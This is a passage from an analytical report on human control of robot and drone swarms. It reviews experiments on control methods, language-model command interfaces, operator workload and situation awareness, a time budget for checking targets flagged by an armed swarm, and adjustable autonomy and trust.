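The experiment also tested O(1) control, in which the operator's effort stays constant as the swarm grows. It used weaker robots in larger swarms, so that 200 of them had about the same total capability as 50. Participants' effort stayed roughly constant, and they did not give more instructions to larger swarms. But each instruction affected more robots, control became less precise, and scores fell. According to the fitted trends, scores were about 120 points lower with 200 robots than with 50 when participants used selection, and about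 220 points lower when they used beacons.

The researchers then ran the missions with no operator, using several algorithms. The table gives the average share of the available points that 100 robots collected. The wandering robots moved at random, as they would have if the operator had done nothing. The seeking robots also wandered, but headed for any object they sensed. The dispersing robots spread out by repelling one another and called up to ten robots to each object.

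| Map | People, selection | People, beacons | Wandering | Seeking | Dispersing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Cluttered | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Corridors and rooms | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Cluttered and structured, no map given | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

On open ground, participants would have done better by leaving the robots alone. On the last three maps, participants did about as well as the wandering and seeking swarms, with no significant difference. The dispersing swarm did better than participants on every map.

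Kolling and colleagues concluded from the smaller drop in people's scores that people adapted better than the algorithms to complicated surroundings. This holds for the simple algorithms, and all the algorithms' scores fell sharply among corridors and rooms. But on the two cluttered maps, the dispersing swarm lost less than a fifth of its open-ground score, while people using selection lost about a quarter of theirs.

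The result is better evidence about how the work was divided than about whether swarms need people. About 75 objects appeared in each mission. To copy the seeking robots with beacons, an operator would have had to place, change and remove a beacon for every object, or 225 actions in five minutes. Participants gave about 39 instructions. The researchers deliberately gave people only general-purpose behaviours but tailored the better algorithms to the task. The simulated robots also recognised every object perfectly. In a real search, somebody often has to look at the pictures and decide whether the object matters, and for an armed swarm that is the decision people most need to make.

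A different experiment favoured human operators. In 2008, Bashyal and Venayagamoorthy had people help a simulated swarm find sources of radiation. The operator took over one robot and used it to push its neighbours away or send them in one of four directions. In this small study, swarms with a human operator were significantly better at finding the sources than a fully autonomous swarm, according to the survey by Kolling and colleagues.

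The two results are compatible, and probably differ because the tasks differ. Foraging rewarded many quick local reactions, which robots perform better than someone with a mouse. Finding a radiation source depends more on where the swarm looks next, so a few well-chosen interventions can help a great deal. In the foraging experiment, people could also look quite good or quite bad depending on which algorithm they were compared with. A manufacturer's claim that its swarm does better with or without an operator therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states the task, the operator's controls and the algorithm used for comparison.

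### Playbooks

A playbook extends behaviour selection from single behaviours to whole tactics. The term comes from team sports, where a team rehearses "plays" and can then start one with a word. A play called "block the road" might send six drones to each end of a road, keep four overhead and hold the rest in reserve. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) cites a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which people coordinated robots through plays and "audibles" (changes called at short notice). One word can direct the whole swarm, so starting a play takes O(1) effort even if the play divides the swarm into groups.

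The main objection to playbooks is that a play reflects the designer's intent, which the operator may not share or even know. Suppose the designer of "block the road" assumed that any vehicle turning back must be an enemy trying to escape, and programmed the drones to follow it. If an operator calls the play to protect a convoy, the drones may chase a vehicle without the operator having decided that they should. Operators are also limited to the plays they are given. If none fits, they have to use the nearest one or go back to steering by hand.

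Some evidence suggests that designers misjudge what operators want. Participants in the foraging experiment had a ready-made algorithm for bringing robots together but rarely used it. They mostly sent the robots to a point themselves, which let them account for the obstacles.

But the same objection applies to every control method, because somebody also had to choose the parameters, the effects of a beacon and the rules for following a leader. Plays at least have names and a limited number of variations, so a commander can review them before the mission, ask what each drone does by default and have dangerous plays removed. Operators can also help to write them. It is a serious problem if nobody outside the design team has examined a play. But an operator who has rehearsed one many times may express their intent better with it than with a string of hurried commands. Plays that include an attack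 are more difficult, because unless the drones pause for the operator to choose the target, the designer has decided in advance what kind of thing they will strike, without having seen the place.

### Orders in plain language

Language models let operators give orders in their own words, which seems to free them from a fixed menu of commands. The software still has to translate those words into instructions the units can carry out, and it can misread them.

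*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for giving drone swarms spoken orders. Speech-recognition software transcribes the operator's speech, and a small language model converts the text into a structured order. Each order contains one of 13 actions, the drone or team it is for, any further details and a confidence score. The researchers tested the system with synthetic voices in 11 accents, without flying any drones.

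| Correctly identified | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| Drone or team addressed | 75.4% | 70.4% |
| Both | 70.5% | 62.9% |

With clean audio, the system got the action wrong in about one order in twelve, and the action or the addressee wrong in roughly three in ten. With noise, those rates rose to nearly one in six and nearly four in ten. The researchers had instructed this version of the system to allow for sound-alike errors, such as "drone too" for "drone two" or "read" for "red". Without that instruction, the results were much worse. The test was deliberately hard. The researchers left out the addressee in 15 per cent of the orders, and some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand.

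Splitting a swarm into teams also creates the risk that an order will go to the wrong team. An operator with a red team over a wood and a blue team over a village depends on the software to direct each order to the right one.

More accurate speech recognition would not remove every error. Ameri and colleagues found that the model confused "abort" with "suspend" when people used phrases like "stop what you are doing". In their system, "abort" makes a drone return or land, while "suspend" makes it hover in place. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) reports that intent was hard to recognise in unscripted French speech to a single drone, even from a perfect transcript. The tested system classified a short, hesitant "tout droit" ("straight ahead") as no command.

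Typed orders can't be misheard, and simple ones can work well. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), models from five providers each had to make a real drone take off, pick a random direction, move a metre and land. All ten combinations of model and aircraft managed it, over twenty attempts in total. Swarms are harder, and most experiments with them don't measure whether orders are misread.

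*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), for example, uses a language model to turn an order into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that tells robots which action to take under which conditions. After extra training, the model produced a valid tree for 72 per cent of orders when its instructions contained no examples, and for 98 per cent when they contained two. A tree counted as valid if it had the right form and used permitted actions, so a valid tree could still send the swarm to the wrong place. The designers also chose the permitted actions, so operators could phrase orders freely, but the swarm could only carry out actions from that fixed set.

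SwarmChat has a similar limit. It suggests four orders based on a few keywords, and the operator picks one or writes another. Eumi and colleagues give no error rate, but in one case they report, the system's intent recogniser classified "run right" as an order to patrol.

*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only before the mission. The operator describes the behaviours they want and demonstrates a hand gesture for each one. The language model writes the code, and the operator tries it in a simulator, then controls the robots by gesture alone. The code produced the wanted behaviour in 91.4 per cent of 270 trials, but in only about 69 per cent when the task was to create a new shape from a less detailed description. Three operators then steered 50 simulated robots through three tasks, with and without disturbances to the robots' wheels, and completed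 all 18 runs.

This arrangement partly answers the objection to playbooks, because the operator now creates the plays. It also lets the operator spot misreadings earlier. In one demonstration, an operator paused the robots to add two gestures, noticed that both produced the same movement and had the model fix the code in 25 seconds. But the robots took their positions from a central computer, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a swarm that organises itself.

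A system can also understand an order and still carry it out badly. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six language models from 2025 written missions for ten simulated drones. When the drones had to form a star without colliding and then land, the best model succeeded in six runs out of ten. Many failures in the study occurred because the models left drones in the air or didn't switch them off. In another mission, the models had to collect sensor readings and start irrigation only if the ground was dry or the air hot. Two of them collected all the readings in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent. One tended to irrigate when it shouldn't have, and the other failed to irrigate when it should have. Newer models would probably do better, but similar errors could occur with any conditional order, including "strike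 only if no civilians are nearby".

Asking the operator to confirm the plan can help a lot. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested ten drone operators on simulated rescue missions with three drones, over 400 trials. When the operator reviewed the model's plan and could send it back, 94 per cent of missions succeeded, compared with 62 per cent when the system carried out its first plan without asking. With a plain language model, without the researchers' additions, 11 per cent succeeded. Review made missions 76 seconds longer on average. Half of the failures without review happened because drones flew into wind zones that appeared during the mission, so the operators were mostly adding information that the model lacked rather than correcting a misunderstood order.

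Confirmation may not work as well for attacks. These operators were checking a rescue plan and could use knowledge the model lacked. An operator who approves a strike may have no such knowledge, in which case Sharkey's objection to mere approval applies.

Asking for confirmation can also delay an order that should take effect immediately. Ameri and colleagues' system asks for confirmation of critical commands such as "abort", regardless of its confidence level. That makes sense if the worst outcome is a ruined survey flight. In an armed swarm, it would be safer to require confirmation before an attack and let the operator stop one with a single word.

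## Checking that the operator can follow the swarm and act in time

An operator may have the authority to choose every target but lack the up-to-date information or the time to judge any of them. In swarm A of the 24-drone example, the drones strike only on the operator's order, but the operator might be looking at positions that are half a minute old, or have only 20 seconds to assess a picture that takes two minutes.

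In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 55 articles on people working with drone swarms and found very little guidance for designers. They suggest building on Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control, which asks that people make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the consequences and have proper training. To meet those conditions, an operator needs usable information about the swarm and its surroundings, a forecast of how the swarm will respond to an order, time to think, and a working radio link.

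### How much the operator has to see

The radio links in a swarm usually have little bandwidth, meaning they can carry little data per second. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment on how much bandwidth an operator needs, in which people steered a swarm in a foraging task under three conditions. With low bandwidth, they received the position of a single robot at each time step. With medium bandwidth, the robots jointly calculated the swarm's centre and average heading and sent only this summary. With high bandwidth, every robot sent its position at each time step. People did about as well with the summary as with all the positions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

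An operator may not need to see each drone's position to steer a swarm of 24. But a summary, such as the swarm's centre, can mislead once the swarm divides. If twelve drones are over a wood and twelve are over a village 2 km away, the centre lies in the fields between them, where there may be no drone.

The experiment was also limited to steering and did not test decisions about force. To judge a strike, the operator needs a detailed view of one place, including the vehicle, the people near it and any homes within range of the explosion. Sending a summary of the swarm's position could free bandwidth for images of that place.

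Displays can also simplify the swarm. Steane and colleagues cite a study in which 100 people compared two displays of 50 drones, one using black dots and the other a heat map of where the drones were densest. The heat map did better on usability and acceptance, though that doesn't mean people noticed more with it. Operators often still need to look at individual drones, for example to find a fault, as Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*.

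An operator who looks closely at one drone can lose track of the others. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display that shows drones moving around a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. In early versions, the view automatically centred on whichever drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. The same problem would affect an operator who spends 40 seconds studying a truck while the other 23 drones keep moving.

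### Delays and forecasts

Kolling and colleagues also report an experiment in which people steered a foraging swarm less well as the delay between them and the robots grew. A predictive display, which uses a model of how the swarm moves to estimate its current state from old reports, recovered some of the loss. Such estimates can matter a great deal, since a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 300 m in half a minute.

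Prediction helps much less with judging a strike. Software can estimate where a drone is because it has the drone's rules and orders, but it has no similar basis for predicting that a child will walk up to a parked truck. Suppose a picture is 5 seconds old when it reaches the operator, who takes 40 seconds to decide. The order takes 5 seconds to arrive, and the drone needs another 10 to reach the target. The explosion then comes a minute after the picture was taken, and a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 500 m in that time. Shortening the radio delay would barely help, because the operator's decision takes up most of the minute. The operator would need an updated picture just before impact and a way to call off the strike.

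A poor link can also give the operator a false picture of the swarm. Steane and colleagues identify degraded data transmission as a major reason people lose situation awareness. A frozen map can look just like a map of a stationary swarm, so the display should show the age of each report.

Even with perfect information, operators have to learn how a swarm responds. In the 50-trial experiment on dispersing or gathering a swarm, beginners did little better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. Their improvement with practice is encouraging, but the task was narrow and they still got one choice in five wrong, which would be alarming if each choice could affect a strike. Before trusting an operator with an armed swarm, a commander should check how often that operator has correctly predicted that swarm's behaviour, rather than rely on hours of training.

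### Neglect benevolence: when waiting works better

Robots that work independently usually do worse the longer an operator ignores them. Researchers call the time a robot can manage alone its neglect tolerance. But a swarm can perform better if the operator waits before giving the next order, a finding known as neglect benevolence.

Suppose 24 drones are flying east in a loose flock, and each one takes its heading partly from its neighbours.

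1. The operator orders a turn to the north. The drones that respond first turn while the others are still flying east, so the flock stretches.
2. If the operator waits, the slower drones copy their neighbours and the flock closes up again.
3. If the operator mistakes the stretching for failure and orders a turn to the south, the leading drones reverse while others are still turning north.
4. Some drones move out of range of their neighbours. They have nobody left to copy, and the flock splits.
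5. The operator now has two groups to direct, and more work than before.

As evidence of neglect benevolence, Kolling and colleagues cite a target-searching task in which operators who gave frequent orders did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between orders. This comparison can't rule out that worse operators simply gave more orders. But Kolling and colleagues also cite other researchers who proved that neglect benevolence exists in linear time-invariant systems, whose response is proportional to the input and whose rules don't change over time. Those researchers also devised an algorithm that finds the best time to give the next order.

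People can learn, at least approximately, when to give a swarm a new command. Participants in one study watched a swarm move from a random start towards a first formation and chose when to send it to a second one. The aim was for the swarm to settle into the second formation as quickly as possible, and the best moment to send it wasn't always the earliest. With practice, participants came close to the best time. A display informed by the control algorithm seemed to help, since people found it hard to see the right moment by watching the swarm alone.

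Waiting may also go against an operator's instincts. Steane and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge a swarm more by its physical characteristics than by how well it is doing its job. Gusts of wind can disturb a swarm, which can reduce the operator's trust and prompt an unnecessary intervention.

A rule that operators must intervene at the first sign of trouble can therefore backfire if the swarm is only moving untidily. This doesn't mean they should wait before stopping a strike, because the experiments measured how well swarms found targets or how quickly they changed formation, not how well they avoided harming people. Regrouping 20 seconds late matters little, but an operator may have only 20 seconds to meet the legal duty to cancel an attack.

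Designers can largely avoid this conflict by separating orders about movement from orders about force. "Hold fire" need not change any drone's course, so the operator has no reason to wait for the swarm to settle before sending it, whereas "return to base" redirects every drone and could scatter the swarm just when the operator most needs to see it. A hold-fire order should also go directly to each drone where the radio link allows. If it passes from drone to drone, it will arrive late at the far side of the swarm and may never reach a drone that has drifted away.

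Some researchers would limit the operator's influence instead. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated robots that explore from a central hub and choose the best of several sites, as honeybees choose a nest. An operator could place beacons on the map. A weak beacon attracted most of the exploring robots that came near it, while a strong one also drew robots out of the hub. In one test, the simulated operator knew about the best site but not about the traps around it, which destroyed robots. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80 per cent with strong ones.

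The result supports giving a swarm some protection from badly informed steering, but that protection may also make the swarm resist good orders. Limits on the operator's influence should therefore apply to orders that send drones somewhere, and never to an order to stop an attack.

### Too much work and too little

Both high and low workload can damage situation awareness. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) explains that a swarm with little autonomy can overload the operator, while a highly autonomous one can leave the operator with too little to do. Overloaded operators may skip checks or attend only to the latest alarm. If operators have too little to do, they may stop watching closely and then have to work out what is happening before they can respond to an emergency.

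Measures of comfort can mislead. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) tracked the heart rate and skin response of people directing a swarm through a language model. They showed more signs of stress when a sequence of tasks failed and they had to return to the model than when the tasks ran without their help. That is a good reason to make plans more reliable, but an operator can also be calm because they have stopped paying attention.

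People tend to over-rely on automation more as they have good experiences with it. Hussein and colleagues report that people are less likely to notice a failure when automation has been constantly reliable, and that high workload and fatigue can make this worse. If a swarm performs well at first, its operator may miss a later failure. Sharkey's objection that people approve a computer's proposals too readily may therefore become stronger as the computer improves. If the software misidentifies one vehicle in 50, an operator who checks 45 vehicles in a mission will encounter about one error, probably after many correct identifications in a row.

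People do still catch mistakes. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team's entry in a DARPA underground exploration contest. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first field event the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The team later added ways for the supervisor to steer the robots. This case supports checking what a swarm reports, but it doesn't show what share of errors a busy operator would catch.

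A swarm's size may also change during a mission, as drones fail, run out of power or strike a target. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects people monitoring the swarm. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

When the number of drones fell by two, people tended to report at least as much workload as when it had been at the lower level all along, and they seemed to carry over some of the earlier strain. After small increases, they reported the same workload as when it had been at the higher level all along, or less. These effects on workload disappeared with larger changes, but accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight drones and improved when it shrank by eight. A commander who sends in eight reserve drones might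 therefore do better to add them gradually.

The test was simple, and software could report a missing drone without human help. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They also consider it impractical to give a universal limit on the swarm size one person can manage, because it depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

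### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They base this on the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. One person wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a mix of small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated. The programme called this person the swarm commander, but the job was largely an operator's. Other people watched for safety hazards and changed batteries.

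The operator could launch a prepared mission plan or order a tactic, such as surveying a building. Software usually chose which robots to send, and the robots planned their own routes. On one day, an operator sent out 74 real robots in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated ones, the operator used 103 different robots.

Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of two operators every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent, were above the threshold for overload. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

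Overload depended less on the number of robots than on what was going wrong. The longest period of overload came when an operator was trying to direct only 30 simulated vehicles while the communication network kept failing. One operator felt "red lined" when they had to pick vehicles by hand because they couldn't trust the software to choose them. The software would mix real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew.

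Impatience may also have contributed. Robots often blocked one another after a mass launch, and the operator normally waited for them to get clear on their own. On the day distinguished visitors were watching, the operator intervened sooner to get the swarm moving. About 16 per cent of the workload estimates during the visit indicated overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The pressure of an audience and the rapid launches could also explain the difference.

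The overall figure of 3 per cent is a rough estimate. The operators couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers took visual workload, which they expected to be a major part of the work, from a model of someone supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. Stress also seemed to inflate the estimates of physical effort. Both operators had helped to develop the system since 2017, so a newly trained soldier might find it much harder.

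A manageable workload also doesn't mean that the operator knew what was happening. At one point the team kept giving orders while the position reports were at least half a minute behind, which one operator afterwards described as "flying blind".

The exercise also largely spared operators the hardest judgement, which is identifying what the swarm has found. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and software looked up what each tag represented, so nobody had to decide from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle. Live video had been of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the images were poor and the links unreliable. Adams and colleagues expect that less certain recognition, or even a few video feeds, could add to the operator's work.

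OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one expert can send out and manage about 100 highly autonomous robots, but it provides little evidence on whether the same person could judge what the robots find.

Xu and colleagues tested awareness more directly by having six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings and answer questions about the mission's state and safety. The pilots could control and supervise five to ten drones while keeping track of the situation. With more drones, their mental load increased and they began to react to exceptions rather than follow the whole fleet.

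That is a small, exploratory study with a different task and display, so it doesn't contradict OFFSET. But reacting to exceptions is risky with an armed swarm, because the operator sees mainly what the software flags. If the software misclassifies a school bus as a troop carrier, it may report the target without warning of any problem.

### A time budget for the 24 drones

A commander can estimate before launch whether an operator will have time to check every flagged target. Suppose each of the 24 drones flags a possible target every ten minutes on average. The swarm produces 2.4 flags a minute, or 72 in a 30-minute mission. If the operator needs 40 seconds to check each one, they can check 1.5 a minute, or 45 during the mission, which leaves 27 unchecked.

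The delay also grows, because the backlog increases by 0.9 flags a minute. If the operator handles flags in the order they arrive, one that arrives after 20 minutes joins a queue of 18 and waits 12 minutes. By then, a vehicle driving at 30 km/h could be 6 km away.

If the operator doesn't have time to check every flag, swarm A would miss targets, because its drones don't strike on unchecked flags. In a version of swarm B that attacks unless the operator objects in time, unchecked flags could become strikes until the swarm ran out of explosive charges, and those strikes might kill civilians.

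The table shows how different assumptions change the result, supposing that flags arrive evenly and operators do nothing except check them.

| Arrangement | Flags per minute | Share of each operator's time needed | Unchecked after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 drones, 40 seconds a check | 2.4 | 160% | 27 |
| 24 drones, 2 minutes a check | 2.4 | 480% | 57 |
| 15 drones, 40 seconds a check | 1.5 | 100% | 0 |
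| 10 drones, 40 seconds a check | 1.0 | 67% | 0 |
| 24 drones, software removes half the flags | 1.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 24 drones, two operators | 2.4 | 80% | 0 |

The practical limit for one operator is below fifteen drones because flags come in bursts. A convoy might produce six in a minute, then none for several minutes. If flags arrive at random and each check takes *s* seconds, the average wait before a check begins is *ρs*/[2(1 − *ρ*)], where *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that checking needs. With ten drones, *ρ* is two-thirds and the average wait is 40 seconds. With twelve, the wait is 80 seconds, and it keeps growing as *ρ* approaches 1. Keeping *ρ* near 70 per cent leaves room for bursts, though the right margin depends on how long a flag can safely wait.

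The result depends mostly on the flag rate and the checking time, and both could easily be wrong. Software tested in open desert might produce twice as many false alarms among farm machinery. Deciding on an attack also takes longer than checking a flag. If the operator spends two minutes considering each of five strikes, only 20 minutes remain for other checks, and unchecked flags rise from 27 to 42. Steering the swarm or dealing with a lost link would take still more time.

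Adams's explanation of why one person can supervise so many robots fits this calculation. In the Oregon State University podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, she says the robots must handle unexpected events themselves, without needing the human even every ten minutes. In the 24-drone example, each drone needs the operator's judgement about once every ten minutes, so the OFFSET result gives little reason to expect one person to cope.

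Software can reduce the load by filtering flags. It would have to remove 37.5 per cent of them to bring the rate down from 2.4 a minute to the 1.5 that one operator can clear, and 58 per cent to bring the load down to 67 per cent. The safest method is to merge reports of the same vehicle from several drones, provided that the software doesn't mistake two vehicles for one.

Removing flags with low confidence scores is more troublesome because it would hide some real targets, along with the doubtful cases in which human judgement may be most useful. The operator would see mostly confident, usually correct identifications, and people become complacent in those conditions. A commander should therefore know what a filter discards and how often it is wrong.

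A second operator would bring the load down to 80 per cent each, if the two could divide the work cleanly. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023), in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, note that many questions remain about how several operators would share a pool of drones. In OFFSET's final shift, two people split the area between them. One felt that this lowered their workload, but the other felt that it raised theirs, because they had to explain their actions and work out who had caused events near the boundary. Each could see the other's orders only after they were issued. With an armed swarm, two operators might each send a drone at the same truck, or each assume that the other had checked it.

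The commander could also search more slowly. If one drone takes 30 minutes to cover one of the 24 squares, ten drones would need about 72 minutes to cover the whole area. At the same flag rate per drone, they would still produce 72 flags, but a single operator could check them because they would arrive at one a minute.

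## Changing the level of autonomy during a mission

In the time budget for the 24 drones, the operator and the swarm divide the work in the same way from launch to landing. But a division that suits a quiet period may fail when a convoy appears. Under flexible autonomy, the level of autonomy changes during the mission. For example, an operator who has been directing the search could let the drones plan their own routes while six flagged vehicles need checking, then take back route planning.

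Hussein and Abbass distinguish three kinds of flexible autonomy by who decides to change the level of autonomy. The human decides in an adaptable system, while in an adaptive system the software decides, using its own estimate of how the mission is going. In a mixed-initiative system, the two share the decision. Designers of such a system might let the software act only when time is very short, or let both make proposals throughout and have a negotiation algorithm choose between them.

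An adaptable system keeps authority with the operator, who must also notice when the division of work no longer suits the situation and choose a better one. Hussein and colleagues point out that overloaded operators may do this late, just when delegating would help most. Operators also differ in temperament. Some constrain the automation tightly and lose time, while others leave it so free that it departs from what they intended. Because people tend to judge a swarm by its appearance, an operator may also take over one that looks untidy but is performing well.

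An adaptive system spares the operator that job, but the software then sets how much control the human has. It may take a task from someone who was coping, or return one at a bad moment. But Hussein and Abbass cite a study of air traffic control in which software adjusted its help to the controllers' workload, which kept them from being overloaded in heavy traffic or idle in light traffic. The workload at which the software steps in also matters. In other research they cite, raising that threshold improved situation awareness in some tasks but only gave people more to do in others.

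Mixed-initiative systems can combine the strengths of the other two, but they can also fail in a new way. If the software changes the division of work and the operator doesn't notice, each may leave the same task to the other.

### What the software measures

Software needs evidence before it changes the level of autonomy. Hussein and colleagues proposed five classes of indicator in their 2018 survey and developed them in *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022).

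| Class | What it tracks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | Whether the mission is succeeding, and at what cost | Share completed, robots damaged, time taken |
| Interaction | Whether the operator's interventions help | Change in performance after an order |
| Mission complexity | How much work the mission gives the operator | Simultaneous tasks, requests for help from the swarm |
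| Swarm automation | How well the swarm manages alone | Collisions, stragglers, splits into subgroups |
| Human state | Whether the operator is overloaded, idle or tired | Brain activity, heart rate, eye movements |

The 2022 paper uses an imagined earthquake rescue to show how the classes work together. A swarm of ground robots collects victims. The robots plan their own paths, while the operator decides where they search and identifies victims in the pictures they take. Then the robots enter a narrow corridor full of obstacles.

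1. The rate of rescues falls. This tells the software that something is wrong, but not whether the human or the swarm is the cause.
2. Collisions, stragglers and requests for help all increase, which points to the swarm.
3. The software gives path planning to the operator and changes the display to show individual robots.
4. Rescues pick up after the operator's first orders, so the software leaves the new arrangement in place.
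5. Once the robots are through the corridor, the operator's workload passes a safe limit, and the software returns path planning to the swarm.

The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new tests, so the example shows only how such a system is meant to work. It also describes a sensible experiment, which would start with a fixed division of work and add one class of indicator at a time to see whether each improves the mission. Hussein and Abbass suggest testing designs on computer models first, because testing people in every possible situation would cost too much. They cite one model of operators' trust that predicted performance in search and rescue to within 2.3 per cent.

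Using more indicators may not help. In another air traffic control study that Hussein and Abbass cite, software adjusted its help using the controllers' brain activity, the complexity of their task, or both. Participants found the work less complex, and thought they performed better, when the software used brain activity alone.

An operator's state is also hard to measure outside a laboratory. The 2022 paper found no swarm-specific research on it. In the OFFSET exercise, stress seemed to distort some of the workload estimates. Software that acted on such readings might take work away from an operator who was tense but coping.

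### Does switching help?

In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) had people operate a simulated swarm that searched for targets. The swarm could spread out by itself, or the operator could send robots to chosen points. In surroundings with many obstacles and narrow passages, the swarm needed some human steering, but beyond a certain point more steering made it perform worse. Operators did best when they used both modes.

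A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues had 20 people with no experience of swarms search for 100 hidden targets with 32 simulated robots that moved as a flock. In five minutes, people found 74.3 targets on average when they steered the flock by hand, 66.4 when a mixed-initiative system chose its direction, and 55.6 when a search algorithm did.

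The mixed system started under the algorithm's control, and participants could switch at any time. If the swarm was finding few targets, the software showed an alert. After ten seconds of continued poor performance, it recommended a switch and began a ten-second countdown. If the participant did nothing, the software made the switch itself. Participants could then reverse the switch.

The algorithm controlled the swarm for 38 per cent of the time. Combining the scores for manual and automatic search in that proportion gives about 67 targets, almost exactly what the mixed system found. Switching therefore seems to have produced no gain beyond a blend of the two. The trigger may partly explain this. The alert appeared when the swarm had found three targets or fewer in the last 15 seconds, but people steering by hand averaged only 3.7 in that time and the algorithm averaged 2.8, so the alert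 would have appeared often under either form of control.

The two experiments probably had different results because mixed control helps only when the person and the algorithm are each better at some part of the mission. A swarm can spread across open ground without help, and a person can guide it through a gap. In the flocking task, people were better overall, so time under the algorithm's control tended to reduce the number of targets found. Nam and colleagues still see value in mixed control because people trusted it more than the fully automatic search. But only full automation clearly reduced their workload, and reducing workload is the usual reason for wanting flexible autonomy.

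The best arrangement may also depend on the person. In *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues had 16 people collect treasure in a virtual city while adversaries chased them. Three drones showed participants where people were, but not which were hostile. Participants either drew a route for each drone, shaded areas for the drones to search, left the drones to decide, or shared control with drones that combined the shaded areas with their own priorities. Participants also played rounds without drones.

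The eight "experts", who had each played at least 1,000 hours of video games, scored highest with shared control, though the differences between arrangements were only marginally significant. The eight novices scored highest when the drones decided for themselves. They did significantly better that way than when they drew routes, but no other difference between their arrangements was significant. Nobody switched arrangements during a round, so the experiment did not directly test flexible autonomy. The results suggest, however, that a trigger tuned to experienced operators could work badly for beginners.

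It also gives a reason not to choose the level of autonomy by operators' preferences alone. Almost every participant preferred to direct the drones by shading areas, and only one, a novice, preferred to give no orders.

### Trust and reliance

In Nam and colleagues' experiment, participants went along with 99 per cent of the software's recommendations to switch. The software made over 40 per cent of the switches itself, so that figure seems to include many cases in which people let the countdown run out. Participants almost never switched without a recommendation. Although they formally shared the decision, the software nearly always determined when to switch.

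People's reliance on a swarm depends partly on how reliable it has been. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass had 32 people supervise drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets, and varied how often the recommendations were right. Participants trusted a more reliable swarm more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. They accepted more good recommendations but rejected fewer bad ones.

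This can cancel some of the benefit of better software. Suppose a swarm wrongly flags ten vehicles in a hundred and the operator catches seven of the errors, so three get through. An improved version makes five errors, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only two, so three still get through.

In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, again with 32 people, the same researchers compared trust based on a swarm's reliability with trust based on its transparency, meaning how far people could see what it was doing and why. People with more of either kind of trust tended to rely on the swarm more and respond faster. They tended to reject fewer bad recommendations when their trust came from reliability, but more when it came from transparency. The researchers conclude that a swarm must be transparent if people are to take part in its decisions,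 especially when it is usually right.

A recommendation to change the level of autonomy should also include the facts behind it. A message such as "Nine vehicles waiting, oldest for four minutes" helps the operator judge whether handing over a task would help, and which task to hand over, while "Operator overloaded, switch to automatic?" gives them little to assess.

### Taking a task back

Taking a task back from software is harder than handing it over, because an operator who has not been doing the task may not know its current state. Hussein and Abbass warn that the effort of catching up can cancel the relief that automation gave. Their open questions for designers include how to return a task to the operator and how the display should help the operator catch up.

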